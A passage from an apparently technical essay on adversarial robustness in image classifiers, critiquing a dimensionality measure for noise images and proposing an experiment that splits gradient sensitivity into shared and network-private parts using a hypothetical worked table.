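They argue that if non-robust features alone caused fragility, robust training would not shrink the whole collection in this way. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a classifier that uses a single predictive pattern can also assign a full-dimensional region to a class. In the 1,024-pixel example, the classifier assigns almost any noise image to the class once the search adds enough of the pattern s_i, and the resulting images still vary in every direction.

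The measure also depends heavily on how far the search moves. If the search barely changes the starting noise, the collection keeps the noise's 3,072 dimensions. Adding ten independent patterns with a variance of 30 each would reduce the measure to about 34, even though the noise would still vary in every direction. Robust networks also usually give only 60% to 70% probability to photographs they classify correctly, so a 90% threshold requires their searches to reach a higher confidence than most photographs produce. The results are good evidence that standard networks confidently label noise almost anywhere in image space, but they don't show whether the patterns behind those labels are predictive.

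### How to measure the two losses

An experiment could estimate how much of each kind of sensitivity robust training removes. Researchers would train two standard networks of different designs on separate halves of a dataset, then train two robust networks in the same way. For each test photograph, they would compute the gradient of the difference between two class scores, then divide the gradient by the typical size of that difference to put all the networks on the same scale.

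Each gradient consists of a part c that the two networks share and a private part q:

g₁ = c + q₁ and g₂ = c + q₂

If the private parts are unrelated to each other and to c, the average of g₁ · g₂ equals the average squared length of c. The rest of the squared length is private. Suppose the measurements came out as follows:

| Networks | Total squared sensitivity | Shared | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
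| Standard | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Robust | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Robust training would then have removed 99 units of sensitivity, about 91% of it private to individual networks. That loss would also include 92% of the shared sensitivity. It would therefore be accurate to report either that most of the lost sensitivity was private or that most of the shared sensitivity was lost.

Two networks could share a sensitivity that doesn't help predict the class, and one network's private sensitivity could include predictive patterns that the other hadn't learned. To check, researchers could perturb photographs along the shared and private parts separately, relabel them by the fixed rule and train new networks on them. The new networks' accuracy on real photographs would show which part carried class information.

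Researchers could calibrate the method by adding a different faint texture to the photographs of each class before any training. They could then measure how much robust training reduces sensitivity to these textures, to estimate the loss of patterns known to be predictive, and to similar textures that never appeared in the photographs, to estimate the loss of useless sensitivity.

The most direct test of step 5 would remove only the sensitivity that doesn't help a network classify images. Researchers could train several networks together and penalize differences between their gradients, which would discourage sensitivity unique to one network but leave shared patterns alone. They would then invert the networks after checking that they still used the added textures. Recognizable inversions would mean that a network can keep its invisible predictive patterns and still produce clear pictures.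 If the inversions still looked like static, the case that robust training makes inversions recognizable by removing those patterns would be much stronger.
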